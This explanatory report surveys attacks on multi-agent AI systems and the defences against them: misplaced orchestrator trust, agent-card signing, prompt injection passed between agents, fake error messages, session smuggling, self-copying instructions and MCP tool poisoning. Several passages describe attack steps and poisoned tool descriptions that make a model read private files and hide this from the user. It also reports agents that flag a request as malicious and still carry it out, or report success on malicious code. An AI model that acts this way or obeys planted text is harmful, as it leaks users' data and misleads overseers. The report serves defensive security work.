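The timing of a correction seems to matter a great deal. The risk reached the final state in 13.4% of tasks when the orchestrator changed course before the first action, compared with 56.5% when it did so afterwards. The source of the correction may matter too. The orchestrator still preferred the risky response 24.0% of the time after a subagent from its own family contradicted it, compared with 3.3% when the subagent was from another family. This comparison is confounded, though, because the risky subagent was called first much more often in the same-family cases.

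Some warnings never reached the orchestrator. A safer response was visible to the orchestrator in 65.6% of OpenCode tasks but only 20.0% of OpenClaw tasks, even when the harness had started every subagent the orchestrator requested. The harnesses ran different mixes of models, which could explain part of this gap. Still, a developer who wants an orchestrator to consider warnings should first make sure the harness delivers them.

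### Hiding, proving or checking

Mao and colleagues tested three defences, all with MiniMax-M3 as the orchestrator. Anonymisation replaces labels with neutral letters and removes model names from the responses. Attestation keeps the labels but checks each subagent's provider and model against a trusted list. Verification before action blocks every change until the subagent has made a fresh, read-only check.

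The table compares the defences on three measures, and lower is better for each. "Missed risk" is a 0–100 score for failing to recognise the danger or how it could spread.

| Harness | Measure | No defence | Anonymisation | Attestation | Verification before action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | Final harm | 17.6 | 18.1 | 24.1 | 17.3 |
| OpenCode | Missed risk | 24.9 | 16.0 | 20.6 | 13.4 |
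| OpenCode | Seconds per task | 153 | 270 | 266 | 341 |
| OpenClaw | Final harm | 16.7 | 14.4 | 16.9 | 17.7 |
| OpenClaw | Missed risk | 25.7 | 19.5 | 26.6 | 32.0 |
| OpenClaw | Seconds per task | 285 | 287 | 269 | 370 |
| Pi | Final harm | 20.6 | 22.1 | 23.4 | 21.6 |
| Pi | Missed risk | 23.1 | 14.0 | 15.1 | 15.2 |
| Pi | Seconds per task | 132 | 160 | 139 | 187 |

Anonymisation was the most consistent defence, improving 20 of the 24 scores that Mao and colleagues tracked across the harnesses. But two of the four scores it didn't improve measured final harm. The orchestrator apparently didn't always prevent a risk it was aware of. Mao and colleagues don't report captured authority rates for the defences, so it is unclear whether any of them would lower the 72.0% rate.

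Verification before action worked fairly well in OpenCode and Pi, but it worsened six of the eight scores in OpenClaw. Mao and colleagues attribute this to OpenClaw's lack of safer responses. The rule also looks weak, because the subagent that would make the change performs the check, and any approved read-only operation counts as a check. A stricter version would assign the check to a different agent and specify what that agent has to examine.

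Attestation raised final harm in all three harnesses, although the increase in OpenClaw was only 0.2 points and could easily be noise. Mao and colleagues attribute this to the orchestrator trusting a label more once it is proven genuine. That is plausible, since the risky subagent runs on a genuine model and the danger comes from its private goal, which attestation does not examine. Signatures on agent cards have a similar limitation.

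### What a card signature covers

A provider can sign its agent card with a private key that it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can then check the signature. A2A Protocol's specification for version 1.0 sets out the procedure:

1. The provider's software sets aside the `signatures` field and certain default values. It puts the rest of the card into a standard form, with a fixed order and no unnecessary spaces, so that identical content always produces identical text.
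2. It writes a short header that names the signing method and the key. The header may also include a web address for the public key.
3. It signs the header and card together with the private key, then adds the signature to the card.
4. The orchestrator's software downloads the card and finds the public key, either at the address in the header or in its own store of trusted keys.
5. It puts the card into the same standard form and checks the signature against it.

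If the signature is valid, someone with the private key approved exactly this content. An attacker who changes the hotel agent's address in an otherwise genuine card will make the signature invalid. AG2's *card signing*, a guide for an agent-building toolkit, notes that encryption authenticates a connection, whereas a signature travels with the card. An orchestrator can therefore check a card that it saved last week or got from a registry.

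A valid signature does not show who owns the key. A fake hotel agent can sign its own card with its own key, and the signature will be valid. The orchestrator needs separate evidence that the key belongs to the hotel chain, such as a copy of the chain's public key obtained earlier. It must then decide whether to trust the chain with the task, which Ghumare treats as separate from checking the signature.

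A valid signature does not show that a hotel agent's promise of free cancellation is true, because the signature is computed only from the card's text, the header and a key.

### When an attacker compromises the real provider

If an attacker takes over a genuine provider, how much a signature helps depends on what the attacker controls.

Suppose the attacker takes over the hotel chain's website but does not have its private key. The attacker can publish a new card but cannot sign it with that key. An orchestrator that has stored the matching public key and accepts no other will reject the card. But if the orchestrator accepts any key it finds on the website, the attacker can publish a new public key there and sign the card with the matching private key. Signatures also give little protection if the orchestrator accepts unsigned cards, because the attacker can leave the signature out.

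An attacker with the private key can sign any card. The signature will remain valid until the hotel chain revokes the key and orchestrators learn about it. A2A forbids the use of revoked keys, but its signing rules don't specify how an orchestrator finds out that a key has been revoked.

The attacker might instead take over the agent's server. The card and its signature are still genuine, and the orchestrator sends guests' details to the correct address, where the attacker collects them. Only evidence about how the agent behaves could reveal the takeover.

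### What A2A requires

Version 1.0 defines card signatures in detail but makes very little of the process compulsory:

| Action | Status in A2A 1.0 |
|---|---|
| Encrypt connections in production | Required |
| Check the server's certificate against trusted authorities | Recommended |
| Sign an agent card | Optional |
| Use the standard form when signing or checking a card | Required |
| Check at least one signature before trusting a card | Recommended |
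| Fetch public keys over a secure connection | Recommended |
| Keep a store of trusted keys for known providers | Optional |
| Refuse expired or revoked keys | Required |

The specification therefore allows providers to leave their cards unsigned and orchestrators to accept unsigned cards. AG2 also leaves signing and checking off by default. Ghumare recommends checking signatures as the first security measure to adopt, and the official Python and JavaScript kits already include the tools for it.

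Requiring signatures would stop some tampering, but it would also exclude honest providers that have not set up keys. A company could start by requiring them from providers it already knows, especially those whose agents handle payments or personal data.

### Ways to tie a name to an agent

The main proposals differ in who confirms that a name belongs to a particular agent. A2A mostly relies on the web's system, in which an agent's identity depends on its internet domain. Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025), in *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols*, compared this approach with CORAL and the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP). They tested software for CORAL and ACP but relied on published research to assess A2A, which had not yet reached version 1.0.

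CORAL uses decentralised identifiers, which don't depend on a central issuer. An agent's owner controls its identifier with a private key held in a blockchain wallet, so CORAL depends on a shared public ledger. Louck and colleagues considered the design robust, but an identifier gives little protection if a gateway doesn't check it properly. The researchers found serious failures in authentication and authorisation at a gateway in the public software.

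ACP used access tokens or, optionally, certificates on both sides of a connection. Message signatures were optional too, and Louck and colleagues found that this flexibility led to tampering and data leaks when developers didn't enforce strict settings. ACP has since merged into A2A, so the finding is mainly useful as a warning about optional protections.

A newer proposal, IETF's *A2A Trust* (2026), has a dedicated registry confirm identities. It is a draft published through the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The registry runs its own certificate authority, which issues signed statements linking names to keys. When an agent creates another agent, the new one needs a certificate from the registry, which applies two checks before issuing it.

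The draft forbids certificates that would let agents issue further certificates. An agent with that power could create other agents without the registry's checks, and every signature would still be valid. The draft also specifies that a certificate establishes identity but gives no permissions. The IETF published a later version in September, with separate documents for policies and for grants between organisations.

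That separation makes sense given TRUSTFORK, where orchestrators gave agents more authority because of who they appeared to be. But a certificate cannot make a model treat identity and authority separately, so the software around the orchestrator has to enforce permissions. For example, it can refuse a payment from an agent that has a valid identity but no right to pay.

Another draft, IETF's *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), would turn agent cards into signed credentials that reveal only selected details. A hotel agent could show that it takes bookings without listing everything else it can do. This would limit what strangers learn from a card and make agents harder to track, but the provider could still sign a false claim. That version of the draft was due to expire on 1 September 2026. Neither draft is an adopted standard.

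### Shared name servers and certificate authorities

Tying identity to a domain makes agents depend on systems they share with the rest of the internet. To reach the hotel agent, the orchestrator gets the numerical address of the hotel's domain from a name server. It then connects to that address, receives a certificate for the domain, and checks that the certificate comes from an authority it trusts.

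These two steps are less independent than they look. A certificate authority often confirms ownership of a domain by asking the applicant to change one of its name-server records or place a file on its website. An attacker who controls the hotel's name-server records may therefore be able to both redirect its traffic and obtain a valid certificate. The encrypted connection will then work normally but lead to the attacker.

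Card signatures can have the same weakness. If the orchestrator downloads the public key from the hotel's domain, it relies on the same name server and certificate authority to get the right key. The orchestrator can also check the key against a fingerprint published in the domain's name-server records, but this doesn't help if the attacker controls those records. A key stored before the attack is better protection, but providers sometimes change their keys, so the orchestrator needs a safe way to accept replacements.

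Failures in these systems can affect many agents at once. If a name server used by several travel companies stops responding, orchestrators may be unable to find any of those companies' agents once the saved addresses expire. A compromised certificate authority could issue certificates for fake versions of agents that have never used it, because software usually accepts a certificate from any authority on its trusted list. With a dedicated agent registry, orchestrators would have fewer authorities to trust, but whoever controlled the registry's signing key could issue a valid identity for any agent in the system.

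## Instructions injected into messages between agents

An attacker with no agent card and no place in the system can still get harmful text into the messages between agents by putting it where a genuine agent will read it. If that agent repeats the text in its output, the next agent receives it as a message under the first agent's name, possibly with a valid signature.

In the Lisbon booking, this could happen as follows:

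1. An attacker posts a hotel review that contains an instruction to AI assistants.
2. The hotel agent reads the review while comparing rooms. It has no power to pay for anything, so the instruction can do little harm at this point.
3. The hotel agent adds a line to its report, perhaps that the hotel needs a deposit in a particular account.
4. The orchestrator reads the report, which doesn't mention the review. The claim now seems to come from the agent it chose for the job.
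5. The orchestrator tells the payment agent to send the deposit, and the payment agent does so.

Developers often divide permissions this way so that an agent that reads strangers' text can't spend money. The division fails if the agent that can spend money acts on what the first agent writes. Security researchers call this a confused deputy problem, in which a program misuses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) compares it to laundering, because the attacker's request ends up looking like a trusted agent's output.

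### Fake errors that redirect the work

Triedman and colleagues distinguish the data that agents exchange, such as an answer to a question, from metadata, such as error messages, status reports and progress updates. An orchestrator uses the metadata to decide which agent to call next. Their attack, which they call control-flow hijacking, targets the metadata.

The planted text imitates an error message and gives a false reason to run a program. The agent that reads the file or web page reports the error, and the orchestrator tries to fix it by calling an agent that can run code. The reading agent only has to report what it sees, so it may never follow an instruction itself.

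The researchers tested three open-source toolkits for building agent teams (AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT) with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Gemini 1.5 models. In the main test, a user asked the system to open a web page that led to a harmful program. The researchers tested each combination of model and orchestrator with three styles of fake error and two phrasings of the user's request, with ten runs of each. An attack succeeded if the system tried to run the program. A modified code-running agent stopped it at that point.

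The average success rate was between 45% and 64%, depending on the orchestrator, and one combination failed every time. Three older prompt injections succeeded in at most 1% of runs. The averages are approximate, because a simple mean of the published rates for each model gives 49% to 77%.

Testing one agent at a time can give misleading results. When a user directly asked GPT-4o to run malicious code, it refused 72% of the time and never complied. In the hijacked multi-agent systems, it ran the attacker's program in 58% to 90% of trials.

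One agent's refusal didn't always stop the attack. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote a harmful program itself, with a comment warning against running it, and the code-running agent ran it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent noted that the code was malicious but reported success to the orchestrator, which ordered it to run the code.

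Running everything in an isolated container would protect the rest of the user's computer, but not the data inside the container. On CrewAI, Triedman and colleagues also tried to steal a user's personal details and succeeded in 3% to 65% of runs, depending on the models and on whether the injected text arrived in a local file or a web page.

### Data leaks through an orchestrator

*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) found that access controls don't necessarily help either. It used a simulated staff database in which one table was public within the company and another held private information, including social security numbers. An orchestrator directed a database agent, which could read the private table only when the user had permission, and a second agent, which could send emails.

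The attacker had no access to the private table but could add text to the public one. The attack therefore had to wait for someone with more authority:

1. A user with access to both tables asks an ordinary question, such as which department a colleague works in.
2. The database agent reads the planted text, retrieves the private numbers and includes them in its reply with a request to send them on.
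3. The orchestrator passes the request to the email agent.
4. The email agent sends the numbers to the attacker.

Every agent acts within its permissions here. The access control would have stopped the attacker, but it correctly allows the privileged user's request.

Naik and colleagues wrote ten attacks, each in two versions, one that used the database's layout and one that didn't. They ran both versions with five ordinary questions and three sizes of database, repeating each combination ten times, for 3,000 runs per model. A run counted as a success only if the correct data reached the correct address. The table gives the number of queries per leak, calculated as runs divided by successes, so a value of 4 means that about one query in four leaked the data.

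| Model | Attacker knows the layout | Attacker does not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 4–6 | 7–9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–17 | 14–20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17–23 | 34–56 |
| o4-mini | One leak in 1,500 runs | No leaks |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No leaks | No leaks |

Hiding the layout slowed the attacker but offered little protection. Naik and colleagues also point out that a leak rate of one in 500 could expose a company of 100 people within five days. This assumes that every employee has access to the private table and makes one query a day, and that every query reaches the planted text. Most companies would probably take longer to reach 500 such queries, but the attacker can wait.

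Claude Sonnet 4 never leaked the private data when the attack relied on an email agent, but it sometimes did in a version without one. In that version, the planted text was an instruction to copy the data into the public table. Claude complied about once in 78 queries with the smallest database and once in 450 to 500 with the larger ones. The same attack never worked when the user dealt with the database agent directly, without an orchestrator. Naik and colleagues hypothesize that training against phishing made Claude wary of suspicious email addresses.

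The most useful result for developers is that the leak rate depended on which model had which role. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini as the other agents, the data leaked once in every 6 to 16 queries. With the roles reversed, it leaked at most once in every 84 queries. In the first setup, GPT-4.1-mini had paraphrased the planted instruction in a way that hid its purpose, so Claude never received the original. A company that uses its best model as the orchestrator and cheap models to read outside text may therefore be less protected than if it did the reverse.

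### Planted text and corrupted agents

How a team passes work around also affects the risk. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) compared teams of four agents in education, law, finance, healthcare and news. The benchmark, presented in July 2026 at ACL, a conference on language technology, has 300 attacks and 100 harmless tasks. It was used to test ten models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1.

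Two of the six attack types alter the user's own request, so they have little bearing on messages between agents. Of the four more relevant types, one places an instruction in a tool's output and three corrupt one or more agents from the start. The table shows average success rates across the ten models in AutoGen, calculated from the rates in the preprint.

| Attack | Orchestrator assigns work | Agents take turns | Agents choose who goes next |
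|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in a tool's output | 27% | 56% | 52% |
| One agent gives wrong or disruptive output | 44% | 47% | 47% |
| Similar agents contradict each other | 10% | 23% | 14% |
| Corrupted agents collude | 4% | 13% | 3% |

The orchestrator's advantage against planted text is less reassuring than it looks, because refusals made up only about 4% of those runs. Most of the rest were failed attempts, some of which a more capable system might have completed. Kavathekar and colleagues also note that the orchestrator is a single point of failure. The collusion figures probably understate the danger, because several runs counted as failures when one corrupted agent completed its harmful task but its partner didn't.

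Agents could recognise a request as potentially harmful and still carry it out. In one run, an agent flagged a request to delete every quiz record as potentially malicious, then deleted the records.

Corrupting an agent from the start shows what harm it can do, but not how the corruption spreads. *ACIArena* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark for injections that cascade from one agent to another.

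### A malicious participant in a long session

Unlike planted text, a malicious agent can adapt to the other agent's replies. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described this attack in October 2025 and called it agent session smuggling. The malicious agent accepts a normal request over A2A, sends extra instructions or questions while the task is open, and then returns the expected answer.

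A2A's waiting state gives a malicious agent a plausible reason to ask for information it doesn't need, because honest agents use the same state for legitimate requests, such as when a hotel agent asks for the guests' names.

Unit 42 demonstrated the attack with a financial assistant that asked an outside research assistant for news about the AI market. The research assistant replied with a series of harmless-looking clarifying questions. In its answers, the financial assistant disclosed its instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation, which included an investment portfolio. The user would normally have seen only the news summary.

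In a second demonstration, the research assistant got the financial assistant to buy ten shares that the user hadn't asked for. This required knowing which tools the financial assistant had. The first attack could reveal that, so an attacker could learn about a target in one session and exploit it in another.

In a long session, a malicious agent can make many attempts. It can see which questions the other agent answers, adapt its next question, and use information from earlier replies to make later requests more convincing.

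There is little direct evidence for this. Unit 42 reported two demonstrations without success rates and had seen no use of the technique in real attacks. In tests on a small Llama 3 model, Qiao and colleagues tried to get a secret from an agent working under another agent in an A2A system. A single prompt failed in all five runs, while repeating it up to 15 times succeeded in three of five. With so few runs, the difference could easily be chance. In a separate group chat, one agent revealed its secret but the other two didn't repeat it, so a leak doesn't always spread.

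Unit 42 considered A2A more exposed than MCP, because MCP servers usually handle isolated requests and don't use AI models. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) reports that MCP's July 2026 revision has a stateless core, and argues that the revision shifts responsibility for security to developers. The stateless core preserves the difference at the protocol level, but a server's own software can still keep records or use a model to write its replies.

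### Messages altered in transit

An attacker who can change the messages agents receive doesn't need to be a participant. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested an attacker who could intercept only the messages to one agent. The attacker knew the team's task but not which models it used or how its agents were connected. A separate language model read each intercepted message, judged how well its previous attempt had worked, and wrote a new instruction for the victim.

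They tested two attack goals on exam questions and programming tasks. One was to get a specific change into the team's output, such as a wrong answer or an unwanted function in its code. The other was to make the team refuse the task. The table shows some of the success rates in AutoGen, where every agent used GPT-4o.

| How the agents are connected | Wrong answer in biology | Unwanted function in code | Refusal to answer biology questions |
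|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: each passes work to the next | 93% | 95% | 96% |
| Tree: agents report to two senior agents | 41% | 90% | 94% |
| Complete: everyone talks to everyone | 44% | 96% | 95% |
| Random connections | 52% | 83% | 89% |

In a chain, no agent rechecks the earlier work, so one altered message affects everything after it. Letting all the agents talk to one another helped when the change was easy to notice. They often caught the wrong biology answer but did much worse with the unwanted function, probably because the code still did what the user had asked.

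The attack's success also depended on when and where the attacker altered messages. In the fully connected team, the success rate for wrong biology answers rose from 44% to 95% when the attacker targeted the last of the three agents instead of the second. In the tree, targeting a senior agent raised it from 41% to 67%. Developers with limited resources should therefore first protect the messages closest to the final decision. More persuasive wording also raised the success rate in the tree, from 20% to 41% across three levels of persuasiveness.

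The team also attacked two existing systems that organise agents like a software company. The attack succeeded in 76% to 100% of cases against MetaGPT, whose agents work in a chain. ChatDev never produced the attacker's function when the target was its chief executive or product officer, but did so in 45% to 69% of cases when the target was its technology officer or programmer. He and colleagues think ChatDev restricted the attack by specifying the goal and output of each phase. But the chief executive and product officer don't help write code, so they may have had little chance to insert the function.

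Signing every message could expose this kind of tampering, under the same conditions as signing agent cards. It wouldn't help against session smuggling, where the malicious participant signs its own messages, or against planted text that an honest agent repeats.

### Instructions that copy themselves

In a chain of agents, an injected instruction can disappear when one agent summarises or ignores it. In *Prompt Infection*, an early study of this problem, Lee and Tiwari (2024) tested injected text that also tells each agent to repeat it in full to the next. The text can assign agents different jobs, so that one retrieves private data, for example, and another with internet access sends it out.

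One study simulated teams in which the first agent read an email, document or web page and the others refined the result. When each agent saw only the messages from its predecessors, ordinary injections rarely got past the second agent. Self-copying instructions could spread further, although their success rate was about 20% lower than when every agent saw the full conversation.

When all the agents shared one conversation, data theft in larger teams worked slightly better, by about 8% on average, if the agents did not have to copy the injected instruction. They could already see it, and having to repeat it as well made a complicated job harder.

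Lee and Tiwari also simulated a town in which agents met in random pairs. The instruction spread from one compromised agent to all 10 agents in a small town after an average of about 5 rounds, and to all 50 in the largest town after only about 11. It spread quickly at first, then slowed as fewer uninfected agents remained.

This depended on a weakness in the agents' memory. Each agent recalled its three top-ranked memories, and the ranking depended partly on an importance score from a language model. The injected text manipulated the model into giving that text the highest score. Without the manipulation, GPT-4o rated the text about 2 out of 10, and the infection soon died out. The town is better evidence that untrusted text shouldn't influence its own ranking than it is of how quickly an infection would spread between real agents.

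### Whether stronger models resist better

Stronger models often recognise more attacks, but they are also better at carrying out the ones they miss. Lee and Tiwari's attacks succeeded more often against GPT-4o than against the older GPT-3.5. When attacks using self-copying text failed, GPT-4o had ignored the instruction in 66% of cases, compared with only 9% for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 more often made a mistake or did nothing, which suggests that much of its apparent safety came from being unable to carry out the attacks.

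Triedman and colleagues found similarly mixed results in their AutoGen tests, where the way the attack arrived changed which of two models resisted it better. With web pages, GPT-4o ran the program in 58–73% of cases and GPT-4o-mini in 88–100%. With local files, GPT-4o ran it in 87–97% of cases and GPT-4o-mini in 35–70%.

He et al. found that stronger models made a team more resistant to attack but also made the attacker more persuasive. It is unclear how much a stronger model helps the attacker, because the reported figures conflict. The paper gives a success rate of 44% with GPT-3.5 as the attacker and 58% with GPT-4o, but its main results list 44% for what should be the GPT-4o attacker.

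In *TAMAS*, closed models such as GPT-4o resisted instructions in tool outputs better than open models did. With an orchestrator, the attacks succeeded 16% of the time against closed models and 39% against open ones. Most of the open models were small, so size may explain more of this gap than openness. *OMNI-LEAK* found no consistent difference between models that reason at length before answering and those that don't.

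These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and current models may well catch many of the same attacks. Tests of 2026 models by Liu and colleagues and by Mao and colleagues give some reason for caution, since those models still trusted false claims about capabilities and misleading labels. But those tests mostly measured misplaced trust in other agents, so their rates can't be used as estimates for message injection. A developer should test the complete team, including its cheapest model, with the kinds of outside text it will read.

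### Instructions that cross from one protocol to another

In October 2026, news sites reported that harmful instructions could pass from agent to agent through trusted MCP connections. Antipov's report for the Russian site SecurityLab, *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP* (2026), attributes the demonstration to the security researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin. In what Mohiuddin calls protocol pivoting, the attacker gets in through one protocol and uses the trust between components to reach something available only through another protocol.

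For example, a poisoned result from an MCP tool might lead the flight agent to send a harmful request to the payment agent over A2A. The payment agent might check requests from external agents carefully but accept this one because it is internal. *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA*, a French report on the same research, also emphasises that MCP servers store credentials and that agents trust other internal agents by default.

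The research behind the headlines was several months old. It includes *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, June 2026), which reviews publicly reported flaws in MCP servers and describes an open-source tool for finding them. The document is an individual Internet-Draft, a type of proposal that anyone can submit. It predates MCP's July revision and has an expiry date of 3 December 2026.

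The two specific flaws in Antipov's report are fairly conventional, although the news reports could give the impression of a single flaw that lets agents infect one another. One let an attacker make Google's MCP Toolbox contact internal or outside addresses, and Google fixed it in version 1.5.0. The other, in an MCP server from the security company Rapid7, let an attacker insert data into a database query and was rated low severity, at 2.7 out of 10. An injected instruction could exploit flaws like these, but fixing them wouldn't remove the trust between agents.

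An earlier analysis of the MCP specification supports the broader concern. In January, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) found that trust could pass implicitly between servers connected to the same system, and that MCP didn't authenticate the origin of some requests servers send to a client's model. Antipov gives no success rate for the chains, so protocol pivoting is best understood as a plausible attack route that combines known weaknesses.

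### Labels, separate channels and structured messages

A defence that made agents refuse every message would stop these attacks and also make the agents useless. Kavathekar and colleagues account for this by combining a safety score *S* with the percentage of harmless tasks completed, *P*:

effective robustness = 2*SP* / (*S* + *P*)

Effective robustness is low if either the safety score or the share of harmless tasks completed is low. When agents took turns in AutoGen, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had the highest safety score of the ten models, at 54, but completed only 17% of harmless tasks, so its effective robustness was 26. Researchers testing defences should report a similar measure, but often report only how many attacks succeeded.

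The simplest defence is to label each message with the agent that sent it. Lee and Tiwari found that labelling alone reduced the attack success rate by only 5%. Combining it with an instruction not to alter the user's request cut the rate to 3%, and combining it with special marks around agents' text cut it to zero. The marks alone also stopped every attack at first, but the researchers then devised a counterattack that succeeded 76% of the time. The combinations are promising, but a determined attacker might find a way around them too.

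Labels add a few words to each message and shouldn't make agents much less useful. Their main weakness is that they identify only the last sender. The orchestrator can see from a label that a request came from the hotel agent, but not that the hotel agent got it from a stranger's review. The surrounding software would need to track the original source and keep marking the text as untrusted after each agent rewrites it.

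That stronger form of tracking can block useful actions. Once the hotel agent has read one review, the software may have to treat everything the agent writes as untrusted, and then everything the orchestrator writes after reading the agent's report. If untrusted text can never influence a payment, the assistant can't book a hotel based on its reviews. Developers need exceptions, such as letting reviews affect the choice of hotel but not the account that receives the money.

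Another approach is to separate data from commands. Triedman and colleagues list several methods, including training models to treat the two as separate channels and giving the developer's instructions priority over outside text. They didn't test these methods against their own attack. Error messages make the separation difficult, because an orchestrator is supposed to change its plan when something goes wrong. An orchestrator that ignored every error report would resist the hijacking but couldn't switch to another fare-search tool during a real outage.

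A safer compromise is to allow the orchestrator only a short list of responses to an error, such as retrying, using an approved alternative or asking the user. It would recover from fewer unusual problems, but a fake error couldn't make it run a program.

Agents can also exchange structured fields instead of free text. The hotel agent might return a price, two dates and a room type from a fixed list, which leaves nowhere to put an instruction. ChatDev's results are consistent with this idea but aren't strong evidence for it, because its agents have different roles.

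Some useful information won't fit in structured fields. A hotel agent couldn't explain that the lift is out of order unless the developer had included a field for it. Adding a general notes field solves that problem but gives the attacker a place to write instructions. Structured fields can also contain false values, so the payment software still needs to check the payee against a trusted record.

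Naik and colleagues recommend putting a monitor before and after every exchange, which could catch some of what the other defences miss. Each check adds delay and expense, and every false alarm interrupts legitimate work. A monitor also needs to see the original material, since Naik and colleagues' GPT-4.1-mini agent paraphrased an attack until it no longer looked suspicious. It must also check images, since Triedman and colleagues' attack succeeded in 27% to 36% of AutoGen runs when the web page contained only a screenshot of the text.

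To counter session smuggling, Unit 42 proposes comparing each new message with the user's original request and ending the session if the message strays too far from it. A strict version would block some legitimate questions. For example, a request for a passport number may look unrelated to finding a cheap room, but a hotel may need one to complete the booking.

Unit 42 considers human approval of sensitive actions the most effective defence, as long as the request for approval appears somewhere the model can't influence. For the Lisbon trip, the payment software could show the amount and the verified name of the payee in a fixed window. This would take the user a few seconds per payment. Asking for approval at every step would take much longer, and users would probably start approving requests without reading them.

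## Harmful instructions in shared tool descriptions

In tool poisoning, an attacker puts harmful instructions in a tool's description. An agent that loads the description can receive these instructions before it opens a web page or gets a message. Many agents may load the same description from the same server, so one poisoned description can reach all of them.

### What the model receives and what the user sees

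When the flight agent in the Lisbon booking connects to an MCP server, the process goes like this:

1. The agent's software asks the server for a list of its tools.
2. The server returns each tool's name, its description and a list of the inputs it accepts, which can include a description of each input.
3. The software copies this text into the model's context window, alongside the descriptions of tools from any other servers.
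4. The user makes a request, and the model plans its work with all those descriptions in view.

A poisoned tool description can influence the model's plan before any tool runs, because the model's input includes the full text. The user usually sees only the tool's name and perhaps a short summary.

Most developers leave these steps to a framework, a toolkit that connects a model to its tools. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) inspected the code of 11 frameworks and found that all of them passed tool descriptions to the model unchecked. MCP itself doesn't limit a description's length or content.

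A poisoned description can have three main effects:

| Effect | Example in the Lisbon booking | Does the attacker's tool have to run? |
|---|---|---|
| Misdirects the use of its own tool | A fare-search tool asks for private files as an extra input | Yes |
| Changes how the agent uses another tool | A currency converter's description changes who receives the confirmation email | Not always |
| Wins work from rival tools | The agent picks a bogus fare-search tool over a genuine one | Yes |

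### The original disclosure

The security company Invariant Labs published *MCP Security Notification* on 1 April 2025. The paper introduced the term "tool poisoning" and demonstrated the first two effects on Cursor, a popular coding assistant.

In the first demonstration, a malicious server offered a tool for adding two numbers. The tool's description contained instructions for the model to read private files, pass their contents to the tool as an extra input, and hide this from the user by explaining the arithmetic instead. Cursor sent the attacker the user's private login keys and a file that typically holds credentials for other MCP servers.

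In the second demonstration, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted server with an email tool and a malicious server with another tool for adding numbers. The adding tool's description contained a false rule about where emails had to be sent. Cursor then sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. The adding tool did not have to be used for the attack to work. Invariant Labs calls this shadowing, and it is harder to spot because the session log shows only trusted tools being used.

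Invariant Labs, which sells security products for agents, demonstrated that the attacks were possible but gave no success rates.

### Poisoned descriptions on real servers

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) ran the first large test, *MCPTox*, using 353 genuine tools from 45 public MCP servers. They used language models to draft poisoned descriptions, then checked them by hand. In each test, a model received one server's real tools, one poisoned tool and an ordinary request. The attack succeeded if the model wrote a call to a legitimate tool that would carry out the attacker's action.

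The average success rate across 20 model settings was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. The paper reports 1,348 cases in the benchmark, but its breakdown by type adds up to 1,497.

| What the poisoned description does | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Changes an input to a tool the user wanted, such as an email's recipient | 46.7% |
| Triggers a harmful action when the user asks for what the poisoned tool claims to do | 36.7% |
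| Triggers a harmful action when the user asks for something else | 26.7% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that attacks that change a tool's inputs are the hardest to notice because the agent still calls the tool the user expects. Models almost never refused to carry out any of the attacks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in less than 3% of cases.

The success rates could be too low or too high as estimates of real harm. In 18.9% of the failed attacks, the model called the poisoned tool itself, which Wang and colleagues counted as a failure because it wasn't stealthy. A real attacker might accept that result. But the test ended once the model had written its call, so a permission check could still have stopped some of the successful attacks.

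Wang and colleagues also took attack texts from a benchmark that hides them in tools' outputs and put them in tool descriptions instead. On one small Qwen model, these attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time, while attacks written for descriptions succeeded 41.8% of the time. A model that passes a test with poisoned web pages or messages could therefore still be vulnerable to poisoned tool descriptions.

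### Helpers that interfere with other tools

A malicious tool can also interfere with a trusted one if its description presents it as a helper for that tool. Suppose the flight agent's fare-search tool requires an airport code, but the user has typed "Lisbon". If a malicious tool is described as looking up airport codes, the agent will probably call it first. The malicious tool then receives information about the trip and can return the wrong code. One described as checking the search results would run afterwards and could change the prices.

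Li, Cui and colleagues studied such helpers in *Les Dissonances*, presented at the security conference NDSS in February 2026. In one case, the trusted tool searched for financial news and needed a company's stock symbol. The agent used the malicious helper to look up the symbol even though its model could have supplied it without help.

They then built a program to test 66 real tools from the public collections of LangChain and LlamaIndex, two popular frameworks. For each tool, the program wrote one helper to run before it and another to run after it, and tried each helper five times with GPT-4o. It counted three results:

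| Result | Tools affected, out of 66 |
|---|---|
| The agent called the helper before or after the trusted tool | 50 |
| The helper collected data connected with the trusted tool | 48 |
| The helper corrupted the trusted tool's input or output | 45 |

A tool counted as affected after one success in five attempts, which is a low bar. If attempts were independent and each had a 20% chance of success, ten attempts would produce at least one success 89% of the time. But many helpers did much better. Among the 50 tools in the first row, the median success rate was 100% for helpers that ran first and 60% to 80% for those that ran afterwards. Corruption was less reliable. In one run, a helper changed a query about Netflix's share price into one about Nike.

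Li, Cui and colleagues narrowed a list of 281 tools to these 66 by excluding those that needed paid accounts or complicated setups, so the share of affected tools could differ among business software. An affected tool also doesn't necessarily have a flaw its developer could fix. A fare-search tool that needs an airport code is working properly, and the problem arises when an agent trusts a stranger's offer to supply the code.

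### Descriptions written to win selection

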